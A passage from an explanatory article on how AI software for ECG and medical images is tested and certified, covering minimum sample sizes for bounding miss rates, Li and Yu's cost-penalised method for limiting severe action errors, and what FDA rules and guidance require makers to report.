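A sample of 59 is also a bare minimum, because a good network may fail the test by chance. A network with a true miss rate of 4% has only a 9% chance of missing none of the 59 sick patients, and even one with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance.

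These numbers refer to patients with the condition. The Utrecht triage study found about 23 acute patients among 1,013 in a month. At that rate, collecting 59 would take two and a half months, and collecting 299 would take 13 months. In a screening programme where 1% of participants have AF, finding 299 cases would require testing about 29,900 people.

Fifty-nine windows from one patient with AF don't count as 59 patients.

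### Limiting harmful actions

Leaving a condition off the list of diagnoses matters because of what staff do next, so *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) sets limits on actions. Li and Yu tested their method on medical images, not ECGs. They defined a severe action error as a harmful decision about a patient with a severe condition, such as sending someone with melanoma to routine follow-up.

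The method gives each patient the list of diagnoses $S$ that minimises

$$\rho(S)-\beta\,p(S)+\gamma\,p(\text{severe})\,h(S)$$

Here $\rho(S)$ is a cautious estimate of the cost of the best action for that list, and $p(S)$ is the probability that the list contains the true diagnosis. The last term is a penalty, where $h(S)$ is 1 if the action is harmful for a severe case and 0 otherwise. For an ECG, the list "normal" might lead to sending the patient home. If the network gave a 4% probability of a blocked artery, the penalty for that list would be $0.04\gamma$. With a large enough $\gamma$, the method would add the blocked artery to the list, and the action might change to a blood test.

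On chest X-rays from COVID-19 research, the severe error was taking no action on an abnormal image. The penalty cut such errors from 4.68% of severe cases to 0.54%. The average modelled loss rose from 0.391 to 1.181 because the method chose cautious actions more often, but it stayed below the 2.935 that would have resulted from always taking the safest action.

The result depends on the costs. When Li and Yu halved the cost of harmful actions on severe cases, the error rate rose to about 3%. Adding the option of referring a patient to a specialist lowered the modelled cost, but at the lowest referral cost the method referred everyone.

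Li and Yu then asked whether they had enough data to promise a low error rate for future patients. They had compared many versions of the method, which made it more likely that one would look safe by luck. Their test corrects for this, which raises the number of cases needed. For the X-rays, even with no errors, it required 242 severe cases to support a limit of 5% and 1,233 to support 1%. They had 366, so they certified the 5% limit but not the 1% one.

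For skin cancer, the method certified the 5% limit for severe cases as a whole and for melanoma, with 302 cases. It did not certify the limit for squamous cell carcinoma, although it made no errors on the 42 cases available, because the error rate could still be as high as 21.6% after the correction. Even without any correction, the upper bound would have been 6.9%, since 42 cases is below the minimum of 59.

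An ECG developer could likewise report a miss rate for AF, based on hundreds of cases, but say that the evidence is insufficient to give one for a rarer rhythm, instead of reporting "100% recall" from a handful of patients.

### What US regulators ask for

Under US rules, makers of ECG software must measure recall but generally do not have to guarantee a miss rate. The FDA's *Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) covers software that people can use without a prescription, such as a smartwatch's ECG function. It puts this software in class II, where devices must meet special requirements. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

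According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the rule requires clinical tests to report sensitivity (recall) and either specificity or positive predictive value. Makers must also test the algorithm on recordings labelled by experts. The rule sets no minimum recall. It also lets makers report positive predictive value instead of specificity, and that figure can be flattering when many study participants have AF.

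The rule requires makers to show that the software can obtain ECGs good enough to analyse. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2345*, the label must describe situations in which the software may not perform as expected and summarise the clinical tests. A buyer can therefore learn that movement spoils recordings without learning how many AF patients received no result.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) goes further, but it is not binding. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and testing patients from the group who will use the product. If software missed 10 of 199 sick patients, for example, its recall would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The guidance also reserves the word "sensitivity" for comparisons with the best available way of establishing the diagnosis. A maker that compares its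 software only with another program should report agreement instead, since both programs could be wrong.

Some other heart software faces stricter requirements. A federal rule on software that calculates simulated heart measurements from medical images requires a confidence interval for every performance figure and forbids makers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Both requirements would suit ECG software, which often produces thousands of readings per patient. The FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* guidance allows makers of hospital monitors to support some applications with a summary report.

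How a study counts unreadable recordings can change its result more than its sample size does. Under STARD, the reporting standard from which the 2007 guidance takes its definitions, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* describes a study that counted each one as an error. In the Amsterdam watch study, the 95% confidence interval for AF recall runs from about 83% to 98% for classified recordings alone, and from about 54% to 76% when unclassified ones count as misses. Both intervals are slightly too narrow because some patients supplied more than one recording.
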